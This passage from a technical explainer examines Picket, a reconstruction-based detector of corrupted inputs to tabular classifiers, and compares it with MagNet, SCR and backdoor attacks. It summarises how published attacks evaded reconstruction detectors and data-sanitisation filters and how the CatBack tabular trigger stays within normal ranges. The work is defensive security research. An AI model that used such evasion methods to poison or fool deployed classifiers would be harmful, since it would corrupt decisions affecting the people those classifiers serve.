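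The tests use different noise. Each random-noise test uses one fixed strength, and systematic noise follows a fixed rule that the random part of the mixture does not contain. The adversarial tests use projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack that takes up to 100 steps of size 0.1 and recalculates the best direction after each step. PGD requires full knowledge of the classifier, and in these tests it could change each attribute by at most 0.2.

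Liu and colleagues stress this difference. It matters because a detector tested on exactly the noise it was trained on might recognise little else. They found that training on the mixture worked about as well as training on the exact test noise for random and systematic noise, and somewhat worse for PGD.

For logistic regression, the most harmful direction is the same everywhere, so 100 small steps end at the same place as one large step of the same total size. For a neural network, that direction can change along the way, which makes it a harder test of whether the detector works on unfamiliar attacks.

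The mixture contains no backdoor triggers, so although a triggered input can be a victim sample, the detector will not have trained on anything like it. If the poisoned samples also got past the filter, PicketNet may have learned that the trigger is a normal combination of values, and the reconstruction losses would then be of little help in detecting it.

### What goes into the detector

For a table with *T* attributes, the detector receives the query's *T* original values and its *T* reconstruction losses. The census table has fourteen attributes, so the detector receives fourteen values and fourteen losses.

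The training filter adds the losses into one score, but the detector receives them separately so that it can learn which errors affect the classifier most. If the classifier relies heavily on hours of work and barely uses marital status, a large loss on hours should count for much more than one on marital status. The original values also help because they indicate how close the query is to the decision boundary.

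The detector itself is a logistic regression:

P(victim) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ), where *s* = *b* + Σ *u*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ *v*ᵢℓᵢ.

Here *x*ᵢ is the value of attribute *i* and ℓᵢ its reconstruction loss. Training sets the constant *b* and the weights *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ. (A category needs a numerical code before it can go into the sum.)

Liu and colleagues train one detector per class because corruption affects the classes differently. In the census example, reducing someone's recorded hours might turn a correct "more than $50,000" into a wrong "$50,000 or less", while increasing the hours might do the opposite. Low hours therefore suggest corruption when the prediction is "$50,000 or less", and high hours suggest it when the prediction is "more than $50,000". A single logistic regression cannot learn both patterns because it has only one weight for hours.

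Even with separate detectors, this form is limited because it adds up the evidence. It can't learn a rule such as "ignore a large loss on hours unless the query is close to the boundary", and can only let a value far from the boundary offset a large loss. This separates C from D only crudely, but a small model is quick to train and less likely to memorise its few thousand examples.

### One query in deployment

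In an invented example, a worker aged 41 with sixteen years of schooling works 40 hours a week, but someone leaves off the zero and enters 4. The classifier would have correctly predicted "more than $50,000" from the clean record, but it predicts "$50,000 or less" from the corrupted one.

The system records that prediction, then uses PicketNet to calculate the three losses. The values below are in standard deviations from each column's average.

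| | Age | Schooling | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the query | 0.25 | 1.00 | −3.00 |
| PicketNet's prediction | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Reconstruction loss | 0.25 | 0.25 | 10.56 |
| Detector's weight on the value | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Detector's weight on the loss | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The classifier's answer was "$50,000 or less", so the system sends these six numbers to the detector for that answer. Starting from *b* = −3, the values add 1.45 and the losses add about 4.28, so *s* ≈ 2.73. The probability is about 94%, so the system flags the query instead of releasing the prediction. If the loss on hours had been 1, with everything else the same, the probability would have been 25% and the system would have released the prediction.

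A 41-year-old with the same schooling who really works four hours a week would produce the same numbers and the same flag, and for that person "$50,000 or less" may well be right. No detector given only the query can distinguish these two people.

The next table compares what the trainer knows when making artificial samples with what the system observes at inference.

| Information | When making samples | At inference |
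|---|---|---|
| The query or noisy record, *x* | Known | Observed |
| The classifier's prediction, *f*(*x*) | Known | Observed |
| The *T* reconstruction losses | Known | Observed |
| The clean version, *x\** | Known | Not observed |
| The prediction for the clean version, *f*(*x\**) | Known | Not observed |
| The correct label, *y* | Known, if the table is right | Not observed |
| Whether anything corrupted the record, and how | Known | Not observed |
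| Whether there is an attacker | There is none | Not observed |

At inference, Picket needs only the classifier's label, not its confidence or internal activations. Creating the victim samples requires more access, because the trainer has to run the classifier thousands of times and usually needs its gradients for the adversarial part of the mixture. A customer of an online prediction service could make the random part but might have trouble with the adversarial part.

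The loss for a category can also vary slightly between runs, since PicketNet compares the true value with four randomly drawn alternatives. If the system draws new alternatives for each query, it could release a borderline query once and flag it when it is submitted again. Fixing the alternatives, or averaging over several draws, would make the decisions repeatable.

### Which victims should each detector train on?

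The published method assigns victim samples to detectors inconsistently. Liu and colleagues train the detector for class *y* on victim samples whose true class is *y*, but at inference they choose a detector by the predicted class, which for a victim sample is never the true class. In a two-class task, each detector therefore trains on the victim samples that the other detector will receive at inference.

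The stars and circles show how serious this could be. The classifier predicts "star" above 5 and "circle" otherwise.

| | Star detector, as described | Star detector, grouped by prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Good examples in training | Stars above 5 | Stars above 5 |
| Victim samples in training | Stars that noise moved to 5 or below | Circles that noise moved above 5 |
| Victim samples in deployment | Circles moved above 5 | Circles moved above 5 |

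The detector as described can get every training example right by flagging everything at 5 or below. With that rule, it would never flag anything in deployment, where it receives only queries that the classifier classifies as stars, all of which are above 5. It would have learned the classifier's decision boundary and nothing about corruption. If victim samples are grouped by prediction, every training example is above 5, so the detector can't use the boundary and has to use the query's exact position and its reconstruction loss.

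The same shortcut exists in real tabular data. The boundary of a logistic regression or a linear SVM is a weighted sum of the attributes, and the detector can compute such a sum itself if it receives the attributes in the same form. Its copy of the boundary might be imperfect, and it would still learn something from the losses, but it is likely to miss many of the victim samples it receives. A neural network's boundary is curved and harder to copy, so the effect would probably be weaker.

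Liu repeats the construction and the selection rule in the 2024 dissertation without correction. The guide to the code that Liu and colleagues released lists a notebook for testing one detector per class, but doesn't specify how the notebook groups the victim samples.

The published results suggest that the experiments did not follow the description literally. With logistic regression and SVM classifiers, where the shortcut should harm detection most, Picket's F1 scores still range from about 0.70 to 0.94. Separate detectors also did much better than a single shared one, which would be strange if each had mainly learned the classifier's boundary. Most likely, the experiments grouped victim samples by the classifier's incorrect prediction, and the written description confuses the two classes.

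The tests may instead have chosen each detector by the true class. The shortcut would then help, because a detector used only on true stars can catch every victim sample by checking whether the classifier labelled it a circle. This would inflate the scores, since nobody knows the true class in deployment. The linear classifiers' scores are well below 1, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, so it's worth checking the grouping in the code before relying on the figures.

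The trainer can fix this by filing each artificial victim sample under *f*(*x*), the label the classifier gave it, instead of under *y*. With two classes, this means swapping the two sets of victim samples. With more classes, a detector needs victim samples from every other class that the classifier can confuse with the detector's own, and the trainer should keep generating samples until each predicted label has enough. All the main experiments have two classes, so they provide no evidence on how well this works with ten or a hundred.

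### What to do with a flagged query

Picket withholds the prediction when it flags a query. Liu and colleagues leave the next step to the user, and the right choice depends on how much harm a delay would do compared with a wrong answer.

Checking the query at its source is usually the safest option. The separate losses show which values fit worst with the rest of the row, so in the example a clerk could start by asking the worker to confirm the hours. If the number was wrong, the clerk enters the correct one and the classifier runs again. If it was right, the system can release the original prediction. But the largest loss does not always mark the damaged cell, since one wrong value can also spoil PicketNet's predictions for the others.

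If nobody can check the source, a person might make the decision without the model, or the system might use a cautious default. For example, a bank could postpone an automatic loan decision. It should not treat the flag as a reason to refuse the loan, because that would penalise applicants for being unusual.

Two automatic repairs are tempting but risky:

- With only two classes, the system could reverse the flagged prediction, because a victim sample's predicted label is wrong by definition. But most flagged queries may not be victim samples. At the 14% precision in the earlier example, reversing every flagged prediction would correct 80 errors and create 495 new ones.
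- The system could replace the suspicious value with PicketNet's prediction and run the classifier again. This would work for the mistyped 4, which would become about 43. It would give the wrong record for someone who really works four hours, and the system couldn't tell that it had done so.

Flagged queries that somebody has checked provide the real examples the trainer lacked at the start. Each confirmed victim sample comes with its clean version, so the trainer can use the pair to check whether the artificial noise resembles real errors. The trainer should also check some queries that the detector released, because otherwise the collection will contain only the kinds of corruption that the detector already catches.

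### When to rebuild the detector

Whether a sample is a victim depends on the classifier, so replacing the classifier makes the detector out of date even if the data stay the same. Retraining the same type of classifier on the same table can also shift the decision boundary slightly, and the old detector might then flag queries that are now safe and release unsafe ones.

| What has changed | PicketNet | Artificial samples and detectors |
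|---|---|---|
| The classifier, but not the data | Keep | Rebuild |
| The kinds of error expected in queries | Keep | Rebuild with the new errors in the mixture |
| The records that survive the filter | Retrain | Rebuild, after retraining the classifier |
| The columns, categories or normal values | Retrain | Rebuild, after retraining the classifier |

The first two cases take much less computation because the trainer only reruns the classifier on noisy records, calculates the losses with the existing PicketNet, and fits a few logistic regressions. The last two require training a new PicketNet, which took Liu and colleagues about 3 minutes for the small pulsar table and 76 minutes for Marketing on their graphics processor.

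A change of columns or categories is easy to notice because, for example, PicketNet has no vector for a job title that first appears after training. Gradual changes are harder to spot. If many people begin working shorter weeks, their genuine hours will fit badly with the patterns PicketNet learned, and the detector may flag more and more good queries. An increase in corrupted queries would also raise the number of flags. Retraining PicketNet on recent records is appropriate when genuine data has changed, but after a burst of corruption it may teach PicketNet that the corruption is normal. To find out which has happened, the trainer could check a sample of the newly flagged queries against their sources.

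## Judging the detector: accuracy, false alarms and informed attackers

Liu and colleagues tested their victim-sample detectors on five tables: Wine, the census records, Marketing, Restaurant and Titanic (a list of the ship's passengers, labelled by whether each survived). On each table they protected a logistic regression, a linear SVM, and a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units. They added random or systematic noise to the test inputs at three strengths. They also added common errors, such as typos and disguised missing values, to Restaurant and Titanic. The adversarial tests used Wine and the pulsar table HTRU2. Every published score is an average over five repeats, each with a new split of the table and new noise.

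The researchers left out Food, the only table with natural errors, because they could not find enough victim samples in it. All the evidence on inference therefore comes from damage they added themselves.

### What an F1 score can hide

Let *t* be the detector's true positive rate and *f* its false positive rate. If half of the test inputs are victim samples, then

F1 = 2*t* / (1 + *t* + *f*).

Flagging every input (*t* = *f* = 1) gives the baseline score of 0.667. The rival method based on the classifier's confidence scored exactly 0.6667 on Wine with both linear classifiers, at all three strengths of systematic noise. It almost certainly flagged every input and so did not distinguish victim samples from the rest.

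A detector that catches half of the victim samples and never raises a false alarm also has an F1 score of 0.667, and would be far more useful than the previous one. F1 does not distinguish between them, and Liu and colleagues do not publish the detection and false alarm rates separately.

The good scores have the same problem. With logistic regression on the census table under medium random noise, Picket scored 0.8602. If the test set was balanced, the detector caught between 75% and 100% of the victim samples, with a false positive rate between 0% and 33%. A trainer deciding whether to install the detector would want to know where in those ranges it falls.

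### Results against the rivals

The most informative baseline uses the same kind of detector as Picket, one logistic regression per class, but gives it only the query's original values, without reconstruction losses. A second adds the outputs of the RVAE, the compress-and-rebuild network from the training-time tests, in place of PicketNet's losses. A third retrains the classifier with an extra "outlier" class for corrupted inputs. The others use the classifier's confidence, the query's ten nearest neighbours, or how the classifier's output changes when extra noise is added to the input. All of them could use Picket's artificial victim samples for training or setting thresholds.

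The next table gives F1 scores, with medium noise in the random and systematic tests.

| Table and classifier | Damage | Original values only | Best of the other rivals | Picket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, logistic regression | Random | 0.8352 | 0.8489 (values plus RVAE) | 0.8602 |
| Restaurant, logistic regression | Random | 0.7726 | 0.7459 (outlier class) | 0.8266 |
| Wine, logistic regression | Systematic | 0.6883 | 0.7937 (outlier class) | 0.7046 |
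| Wine, neural network | Systematic | 0.6760 | 0.7190 (outlier class) | 0.6034 |
| HTRU2, linear SVM | Adversarial | 0.9409 | 0.9399 (values plus RVAE) | 0.9438 |
| Titanic, logistic regression | Common errors | 0.5633 | 0.6792 (nearest neighbours) | 0.8905 |

Picket had the highest score in 28 of the 36 combinations of table, classifier and noise type (medium random, medium systematic or adversarial). The eight exceptions were all on Wine, where the outlier-class method did well. That method was erratic on other tables, scoring only 0.2211 on HTRU2 with an SVM under attack. It also requires changing the classifier, whereas Picket can be added to one already in use.

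The method that adds noise to the input did badly almost everywhere, scoring 0.2224 on the census example and 0.1409 on Titanic. Its designers developed it for adversarial images, where noise can cancel an attacker's carefully chosen changes. Liu and colleagues explain that adding noise makes little difference to simpler models of tabular data, especially when the original damage was not adversarial.

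Some of Picket's wins are narrow. The margin on HTRU2 is 0.0029, and the published F1 tables do not show how much scores varied between repeats. Liu and colleagues did run significance tests, but the five random splits of a dataset share most of their records, so the repeats are less independent than a standard test assumes. Large gaps, such as those on Restaurant, are therefore more convincing than a small gap marked as significant.

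### How much reconstruction adds

A detector that uses only the original values comes close to Picket's scores. Many victim samples lie just on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so a detector can catch them by flagging predictions near the boundary, without knowing whether any value is out of place. This works especially well for the adversarial inputs, because the attack could move each attribute by at most 0.2 standard deviations, so none of the victim samples moved far.

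Adding PicketNet's losses raised F1 in 35 of the same 36 comparisons. The average gain was about 0.032 for random noise, 0.017 for systematic noise and 0.014 for adversarial noise.

These small gains in F1 can remove many false alarms. If both versions of the census detector caught 85% of the victim samples, an increase in F1 from 0.8352 to 0.8602 would mean a drop in the false positive rate from about 18.5% to about 12.6%, or roughly a third fewer false alarms. On Restaurant, the same calculation gives a drop from 35% to 21%.

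The reconstruction losses helped most with common errors on Titanic, where they raised the score for logistic regression from 0.5633 to 0.8905 and for the neural network from 0.6100 to 0.8205. They made almost no difference to common errors on Restaurant, probably because Titanic has numerical columns and Restaurant has none. A missing value recorded as 99999 is far outside the range of the artificial training samples, and a detector that only adds up weighted values may respond to it in the wrong direction. The reconstruction loss for that cell is very large whether the value is too high or too low.

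For Wine with a neural network, adding the reconstruction losses lowered the detector's F1 from 0.6882 to 0.6713 under weak random noise, but raised it from 0.7125 to 0.7631 under medium noise and from 0.6805 to 0.7803 under strong noise. Reconstruction is unreliable when the damage is slight because the losses barely change, so they mostly give the detector irrelevant numbers to fit.

The results for systematic noise are harder to explain. On the same table and classifier, the losses made detection worse at every strength, and Picket's scores of 0.6058, 0.6034 and 0.5967 were all below the 0.667 that comes from flagging everything. The RVAE's outputs also lowered the score, from 0.6760 to 0.5689 at medium strength, so the fault is probably not specific to PicketNet. One possible cause is that the artificial random noise is as likely to raise a number as to lower it, while the systematic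 noise always shifts numbers by the same fixed amount. A detector could learn a connection between losses and errors from the random noise that does not hold for the systematic noise.

### Which parts of the design matter

Liu and colleagues also compared Picket with two simpler versions of itself. One used a single detector for all classes, with the same values and losses. The other added up the losses, as the training filter does, and flagged inputs with a high total. The table shows their F1 scores for logistic regression classifiers, along with those of the values-only method from the main tests.

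| Detector | Wine, adversarial | Census, systematic | Marketing, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per class, values and losses | 0.8188 | 0.8489 | 0.8553 |
| One per class, values only | 0.7899 | 0.8281 | 0.8366 |
| Single detector, values and losses | 0.7023 | 0.6710 | 0.7740 |
| Total of the losses only | 0.6885 | 0.7197 | 0.7343 |

On the census table, the single detector was barely better than flagging everything, even though it had the same information about each query as the per-class version. A single set of weights cannot account for corruption affecting the two classes differently.

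The total loss did poorly because it measures only how damaged an input looks. Splitting the detector by class and giving it the original values therefore helped more than reconstruction, although combining them with reconstruction worked best.

Training on the exact test noise instead of Picket's mixture helped little with random and systematic noise. On the census table with systematic noise, the mixture did slightly better for all three classifiers (0.8501 against 0.8372 for logistic regression), perhaps because more varied examples keep the detector from relying on one peculiarity of the noise. On Marketing, the two training methods did almost equally well.

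Under the adversarial attack on Wine, however, knowing the noise raised F1 from 0.8197 to 0.8646 for logistic regression, from 0.8291 to 0.8812 for the SVM and from 0.7442 to 0.7790 for the neural network. The trainer is least likely to guess the noise correctly in this case, because the attacker chooses it.

The detector is reasonably fast. For a batch of 100 census records, PicketNet took 0.43 seconds to calculate the losses on a V100 graphics processor, and the per-class detectors took under a thousandth of a second. Logistic regression took 0.001 seconds for the same batch, so adding Picket made each prediction several hundred times slower. Even so, checking 10,000 queries would take only about 43 seconds. A service that must answer each query immediately might benefit less from the graphics processor than these batched figures suggest.

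### When victim samples are rare

Half of the test inputs were probably victim samples, but a deployed classifier will normally receive far fewer. Even Food, where almost a third of the records contain errors, had too few victim samples for a test.

Deliberate attacks can be rare too. *TabularBench*, by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, tests classifiers on a table of network traffic in which only 0.7% of the records belong to the rarer class. This shows how uncommon the cases of interest can be in security work, though it doesn't measure how often victim samples occur.

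Suppose 1% of 10,000 queries are victim samples, and a detector catches 85% of them with a false positive rate of 15%. On a balanced test, these rates would give an F1 of 0.85, close to many of Picket's better results.

| | Victim samples | Other queries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 85 | 1,485 | 1,570 |
| Released | 15 | 8,415 | 8,430 |

Only 85 of the 1,570 flags would be correct, a precision of about 5.4%. The system would withhold almost one prediction in six, and staff would have to check about 18 flagged queries to find each victim sample. At two minutes per check, reviewing all the flags would take about 52 hours. F1 would fall from 0.85 to about 0.10 with the same detector.

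To find out what would make the flags useful, let *π* be the share of victim samples among the queries and *P* the precision the operator wants. The highest acceptable false positive rate is

*f* = *tπ*(1 − *P*) / [*P*(1 − *π*)].

| Precision wanted | False alarms allowed in 10,000 queries | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 340 | 3.4% |
| 50% | 85 | 0.86% |
| 80% | 21 | 0.21% |

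For half of the flags to be correct, the detector would need a false positive rate about 17 times lower than the assumed 15%. Staff would then have 170 flags to check, which would take under six hours.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the true positive rate stays at 85%. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more victim samples. If the stricter detector caught only 40 of the 100, precision would be 32%. Someone choosing a detector therefore needs to know its true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% or lower, which Picket's F1 scores do not provide.

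F1 on a balanced test can even rank two detectors in the wrong order. A detector that catches 45% of victim samples and flags 4% of other inputs scores only about 0.60 on a balanced test, lower than the detector above and lower than flagging everything. But in 10,000 inputs with 1% victim samples, it would raise 45 correct flags and 396 false ones, a precision of about 10%, nearly twice that of the first detector. Picket's poor score of 0.6034 on Wine could come from a cautious detector of this kind or from a useless one.

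The tests also leave out clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. On the census table, logistic regression misclassified 17.6% of clean test records. At that rate, about 1,740 of the 9,900 other queries in the example would be misclassified for reasons other than corruption. Flagging one of these counts as a false alarm because it does not meet the definition of a victim sample, but the operator may still find the flag useful.

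If the detector flagged these queries at the same 15% rate, 22% of its flags would be on wrong predictions of some kind. This is hardly better than picking queries at random, which would find a wrong prediction about 18% of the time. The real figure could be higher than 22%, since clean errors tend to lie near the decision boundary and the detector may flag them more often.

The precision a detector needs depends on the consequences of a false alarm. The operator can measure the real share of victim samples, rather than assume it is 1%, by having staff trace a random selection of queries to their sources.

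### Attackers who know about the detector

Liu and colleagues present Picket as protection against adversarial corruption as well as ordinary errors. Their tests included a PGD attack that used full knowledge of the classifier but was not designed to avoid the detector. The paper reports no tests against an adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and looks for inputs that fool the classifier without being flagged. It also reports no tests on inputs containing backdoor triggers.

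The scores from 0.74 to 0.94 under PGD therefore measure how well Picket detects attackers who don't know about it or ignore it. Some attackers may be like this, but the scores are not evidence of how well Picket detects determined ones.

#### What happened to MagNet

*MagNet* (2017), an earlier reconstruction detector, shows how much this can matter. It protects image classifiers with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it. Because the autoencoders train on normal images, they should rebuild unusual ones with large errors, and the system rejects images with such errors. A second component, the reformer, replaces the remaining images with their rebuilt versions to remove small adversarial changes. *MagNet* argues that this defence would generalise well to new attacks because its detectors were trained without adversarial examples.

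Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested MagNet against an attacker who knew the classifier and that the defence was in place, but did not know the parameters of the defender's autoencoders. MagNet's designers had claimed it was secure against such an attacker. The attack succeeded on 99% of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on 100% from CIFAR-10.

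MagNet made the attacker's task slightly harder. The average change needed to fool the system, measured as the distance between original and altered images, rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. But the changes were still small, and keeping MagNet's parameters secret did not help, because the attacker could train similar autoencoders and design the altered images to fool those.

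MagNet's failure does not prove that Picket would fail. Picket's detector also uses the original values, trains on artificial victim samples and has separate weights for each class. It works on tables instead of images, and an attacker who alters a loan application may control only a few columns, whereas one who alters a digital image can usually change every pixel.

These differences do not show that Picket is safe. Its detector adds up values and losses, so an attacker might offset a suspicious loss in one column with changes elsewhere. Like any reconstruction model, PicketNet gives small losses to values that agree with one another, even when they are false.

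#### Attacks designed to pass data filters

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five kinds of filter that remove unusual records before a linear classifier is trained. These included filters that remove records far from the average of their class, records far from their nearest neighbours, and records that a preliminary classifier fits badly. Another measures distance along the line between the two classes' averages.

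The fifth filter is a simple one related to Picket's. It finds the main patterns in the data, rebuilds each record from those patterns, and scores the part it cannot rebuild. Clean records should mostly follow the patterns, so poisoned records should leave a large remainder.

Older poisoning attacks, which ignored filters, failed against these defences. Koh and colleagues then designed three attacks to evade the filters. Adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam-detection emails and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB film reviews. The attacker could coordinate the poisoned samples so that none had to look unusual individually. For example, a record far from all genuine data can pass a nearest-neighbour filter if a few other poisoned records are close to it.

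These attackers knew the clean training data, the test data and the trainer's procedure, which few real attackers would. Koh and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that a defence should work even against attackers who know this much. They warn that testing only against basic attacks can give "a false sense of security".

Picket's training filter has one advantage over the five that the 2018 attacks defeated. It also removes records with unusually low losses, a rule that Liu and colleagues took from the 2018 work on concentrated poison, so it might catch some of those attacks. But the poisoning attack in Picket's own tests aimed only to increase the classifier's error and did not try to keep the poisoned records' losses between the filter's two thresholds. The filter's good results therefore have the same limitation as the detector's.

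However, a backdoor in an image classifier must both escape detection and survive the trainer's attempts to repair the model, and Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) point out in *Pick your Poison* that these goals conflict. Adding poisoned samples makes the backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. The paper's defences repaired every backdoored model tested on CIFAR-10 using trusted images equal to 1% of the training data, and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. They needed 2.5% on ImageNet, a much larger dataset.

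This suggests that an imperfect filter can still be useful if it forces an attacker to use less poison, because a later repair may remove what remains. Picket includes no repair step, and the 2023 results concern images, so a trainer with tabular data would have to test the combination of filtering and repair.

#### Later evidence on tables

Simonetto and colleagues studied how easily attackers can fool classifiers of tabular data. To be realistic, their attacks had to leave some columns unchanged and keep others consistent, so that a total, for example, still equalled the sum of its parts. Even within these limits, the attacks cut a credit-scoring model's accuracy from 69.5% to 7.9%. The same type of model, when trained on adversarial examples, had an accuracy of 70.3% under attack.

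Other models held up much better without special training. One credit-scoring model fell only from 66.4% to 53.6%, and the malware classifiers lost at most two percentage points. The benchmark doesn't test detectors, but it suggests that a trainer should find out how vulnerable the classifier is and consider adversarial training before relying on a detector.

It also suggests a harder test for Picket. Altered inputs that respect the relationships between columns should be closer to the patterns PicketNet has learned than inputs altered without regard to those relationships, so their reconstruction losses may be lower. The PGD attack in Picket's tests limited the size of each change but did not require changes to respect these relationships.

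Backdoor attacks on tables have also improved. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2026) developed a trigger that can alter both numerical and categorical columns while keeping every value within its normal range. They tested it on five tables and four types of model, including XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. In most cases, the models gave nearly every triggered input the attacker's label. The attack also worked on Google's commercial Vertex AI service.

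Existing defences performed poorly against the backdoor. Spectral signatures, which looks for a separate group of poisoned records inside the network, failed in more than 78% of cases even under the settings least favourable to the attacker. Fine-Pruning, which removes parts of a network that are inactive on clean data, failed in more than 75% of cases. Neural Cleanse, which tries to work out the trigger from the finished model, and Beatrix, another backdoor detector, detected nothing. Popular outlier detectors also missed the backdoor.

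Tajalli and colleagues assumed an attacker with access to the whole training set, so an outsider who can contribute only a few records might be less successful. The four backdoor defences work differently from Picket, so their failure does not show how Picket would perform. Still, their failure means that a trainer cannot assume a trigger will stand out just because a table has only a few columns, each with a known range.

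#### A more demanding test

Carlini and Wagner recommend that researchers attack their own defence with full knowledge of it before claiming it is robust. For Picket, this would mean counting an attack as successful only if the classifier gives the wrong answer and the detector lets it through. Researchers would also have to report the detector's false positive rate, since a detector that flags everything would defeat every attack but be useless.

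Reducing false alarms makes a detector easier to evade. If 1% of samples are victim samples, the operator needs a false positive rate below 1% for most flags to be correct, but raising the threshold to achieve that rate gives an attacker more room to stay below it. MagNet's threshold was set to reject only 0.1% of normal images, which would have been low enough for practical use, and almost every adversarial image passed.

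## Using reconstruction on images and image encoders

A colour picture 224 pixels wide and high contains 150,528 numbers, while a census record has fourteen attributes. Hiding each value in turn, as Picket does, would be very slow on such a picture and would reveal little, because a pixel is usually easy to guess from its neighbours whether or not the picture carries a trigger. Image detectors therefore rebuild more than one value at a time. MagNet rebuilt whole pictures and measured the error in pixels, but it failed against an informed attacker.

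Two methods from 2026 measure reconstruction error without comparing pixels. SCR looks for poisoned samples among training images by reconstructing a classifier's internal activations for each image. DEFUSE looks for triggered inputs at inference. It reconstructs an image from a suspect model's embedding of it and checks whether the two images show the same thing.

Researchers had already begun to move away from pixels. Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić (2024), in *Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning*, pointed out that a generative model of raw pixels may rate a strange picture as highly probable. They modelled each class in the internal features of a network that had learned without labels, and they looked for suspicious classes before suspicious images. SCR works in the same order. (Reconstruction can also protect a model without detecting anything, as Wang, Hong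 and colleagues (2022), in *Trap and Replace*, showed by using it as an extra training task.)

### SCR: rebuilding an image's features from trusted images

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the antivirus attack, considers a trainer who collects images from contributors, one of whom may have planted a backdoor with a single target label. The trainer doesn't know the trigger, the target or the amount of poison, but has 30 trusted, correctly labelled images of each class.

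The trainer first trains an ordinary classifier on all the data, including any poison. For each image, SCR takes the activations of a late layer as the image's features, *h*, a list of *d* numbers. It helps that the classifier has probably learned the backdoor by this point, because the trigger is then likely to affect the features.

SCR next looks for the mixture of trusted images with the same label whose features come closest to *h*. It chooses weights *α*ⱼ that minimise

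‖*h* − Σ *α*ⱼ*h*ⱼ‖² + *λ*‖*α*‖²,

where *h*ⱼ are the features of trusted image *j*. No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to 1. The second term discourages SCR from putting nearly all the weight on one or two images. Whatever the mixture cannot reproduce is the residual:

*r* = *h* − Σ *α*ⱼ*h*ⱼ.

Each inspected image gets its own weights, which matters because a class can contain very different pictures. In an invented example with four-number features, the two trusted airplane images have features (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0, 0), which average to (2, 2, 0, 0).

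| Image labelled "airplane" | Features | Distance from the class average | Closest mixture | Residual | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean jet | (3, 1, 0, 0) | 1.41 | (3, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Picture with a trigger | (2, 2, 1, 0) | 1 | (2, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Clean seaplane on a lake | (1, 3, 0, 2) | 2.45 | (1, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 2) | 2 |

The clean jet is farther from the average than the picture with the trigger, so ranking by that distance wrongly makes the jet look more suspicious. The mixture corrects this error because it reproduces the jet exactly. The seaplane is also clean, but it leaves the largest residual because neither trusted image shows water, so a filter that removed the largest residuals would discard it first.

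### Looking for a shift that many images share

One seaplane is an oddity. If hundreds of residuals in a class point the same way, they probably have a common cause, and a trigger added to all of those images would be one. SCR therefore fits a mixture of two clouds to the residuals of each class:

*p*(*r*) = (1 − *π*) N(*r*; 0, *I*) + *π* N(*r*; *u*, *I*).

N is a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. The first distribution is centred on zero and represents images that the trusted images explain well. The second is shifted by *u*, and *π* is the share of images in it. A standard iterative algorithm estimates *u* and *π* from the residuals.

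Harmless variation can also produce a displaced cloud, for instance if a fifth of the airplanes are seaplanes. SCR therefore compares the strength of the shift, *U* = ‖*u*‖/√*d*, across all classes:

*Z* = (*U* − median of *U*) / MAD.

MAD is the median absolute deviation, which measures how far a typical class lies from the median. SCR examines a class further only if its *Z* is above 10. Suppose nine classes have strengths of 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.11, 0.12, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.13, and the tenth has 0.40. The median is 0.115 and the MAD is 0.015, so the tenth class gets a *Z* of 19 and no other class gets more than 1.

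Within a suspicious class, SCR scores each image by how far its residual extends along the shared shift:

*s* = *u*·*r* / ‖*u*‖.

If *u* points along the third feature in the earlier table, the picture with the trigger scores 1 and the seaplane scores 0, although the seaplane's residual is twice as large. The two-cloud model also justifies the score, because the log-likelihood ratio of the displaced cloud to the central one is *u*·*r* − ‖*u*‖²/2, which increases with *s*.

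To set a threshold, SCR rebuilds each trusted image from the other 29 in its class and scores the residuals in the same way. The threshold is

mean + *t* × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/*m*),

where *m* is the number of trusted images in the class and *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution. With 30 images and a nominal 1% of clean images above the threshold, *t* is about 2.46, so the threshold lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. SCR removes every image above it and keeps all the images in the classes it did not examine.

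### How much poison SCR removes

Yang and colleagues tested twelve backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, eight that change labels and four that leave them correct. They used nine on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, because three of the attacks with correct labels succeeded less than 80% of the time there. Most attacks poisoned 1% or 5% of the data. The last column below gives the share of triggered inputs that still got the attacker's label after the trainer removed the flagged images and trained a new classifier.

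| Dataset | Classes | Poison caught | Clean images flagged | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 99.71% | 1.96% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 99.87% | 0.43% | 0.08% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 99.81% | 0.23% | 0.12% |

The best of eight rival detectors, none of which rebuilds features from trusted images, caught on average 86%, 69% and 87% of the poison on the three datasets. SCR caught at least 98% in every test. When the training data contained no poison, SCR flagged no classes and removed nothing.

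BadNets, the classic small-patch attack, poisoned 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. SCR caught 491 of them (98.2%) and missed nine. It also flagged about 505 of the 49,500 clean images (1.02%). Slightly more than half of the 996 images it removed were therefore clean.

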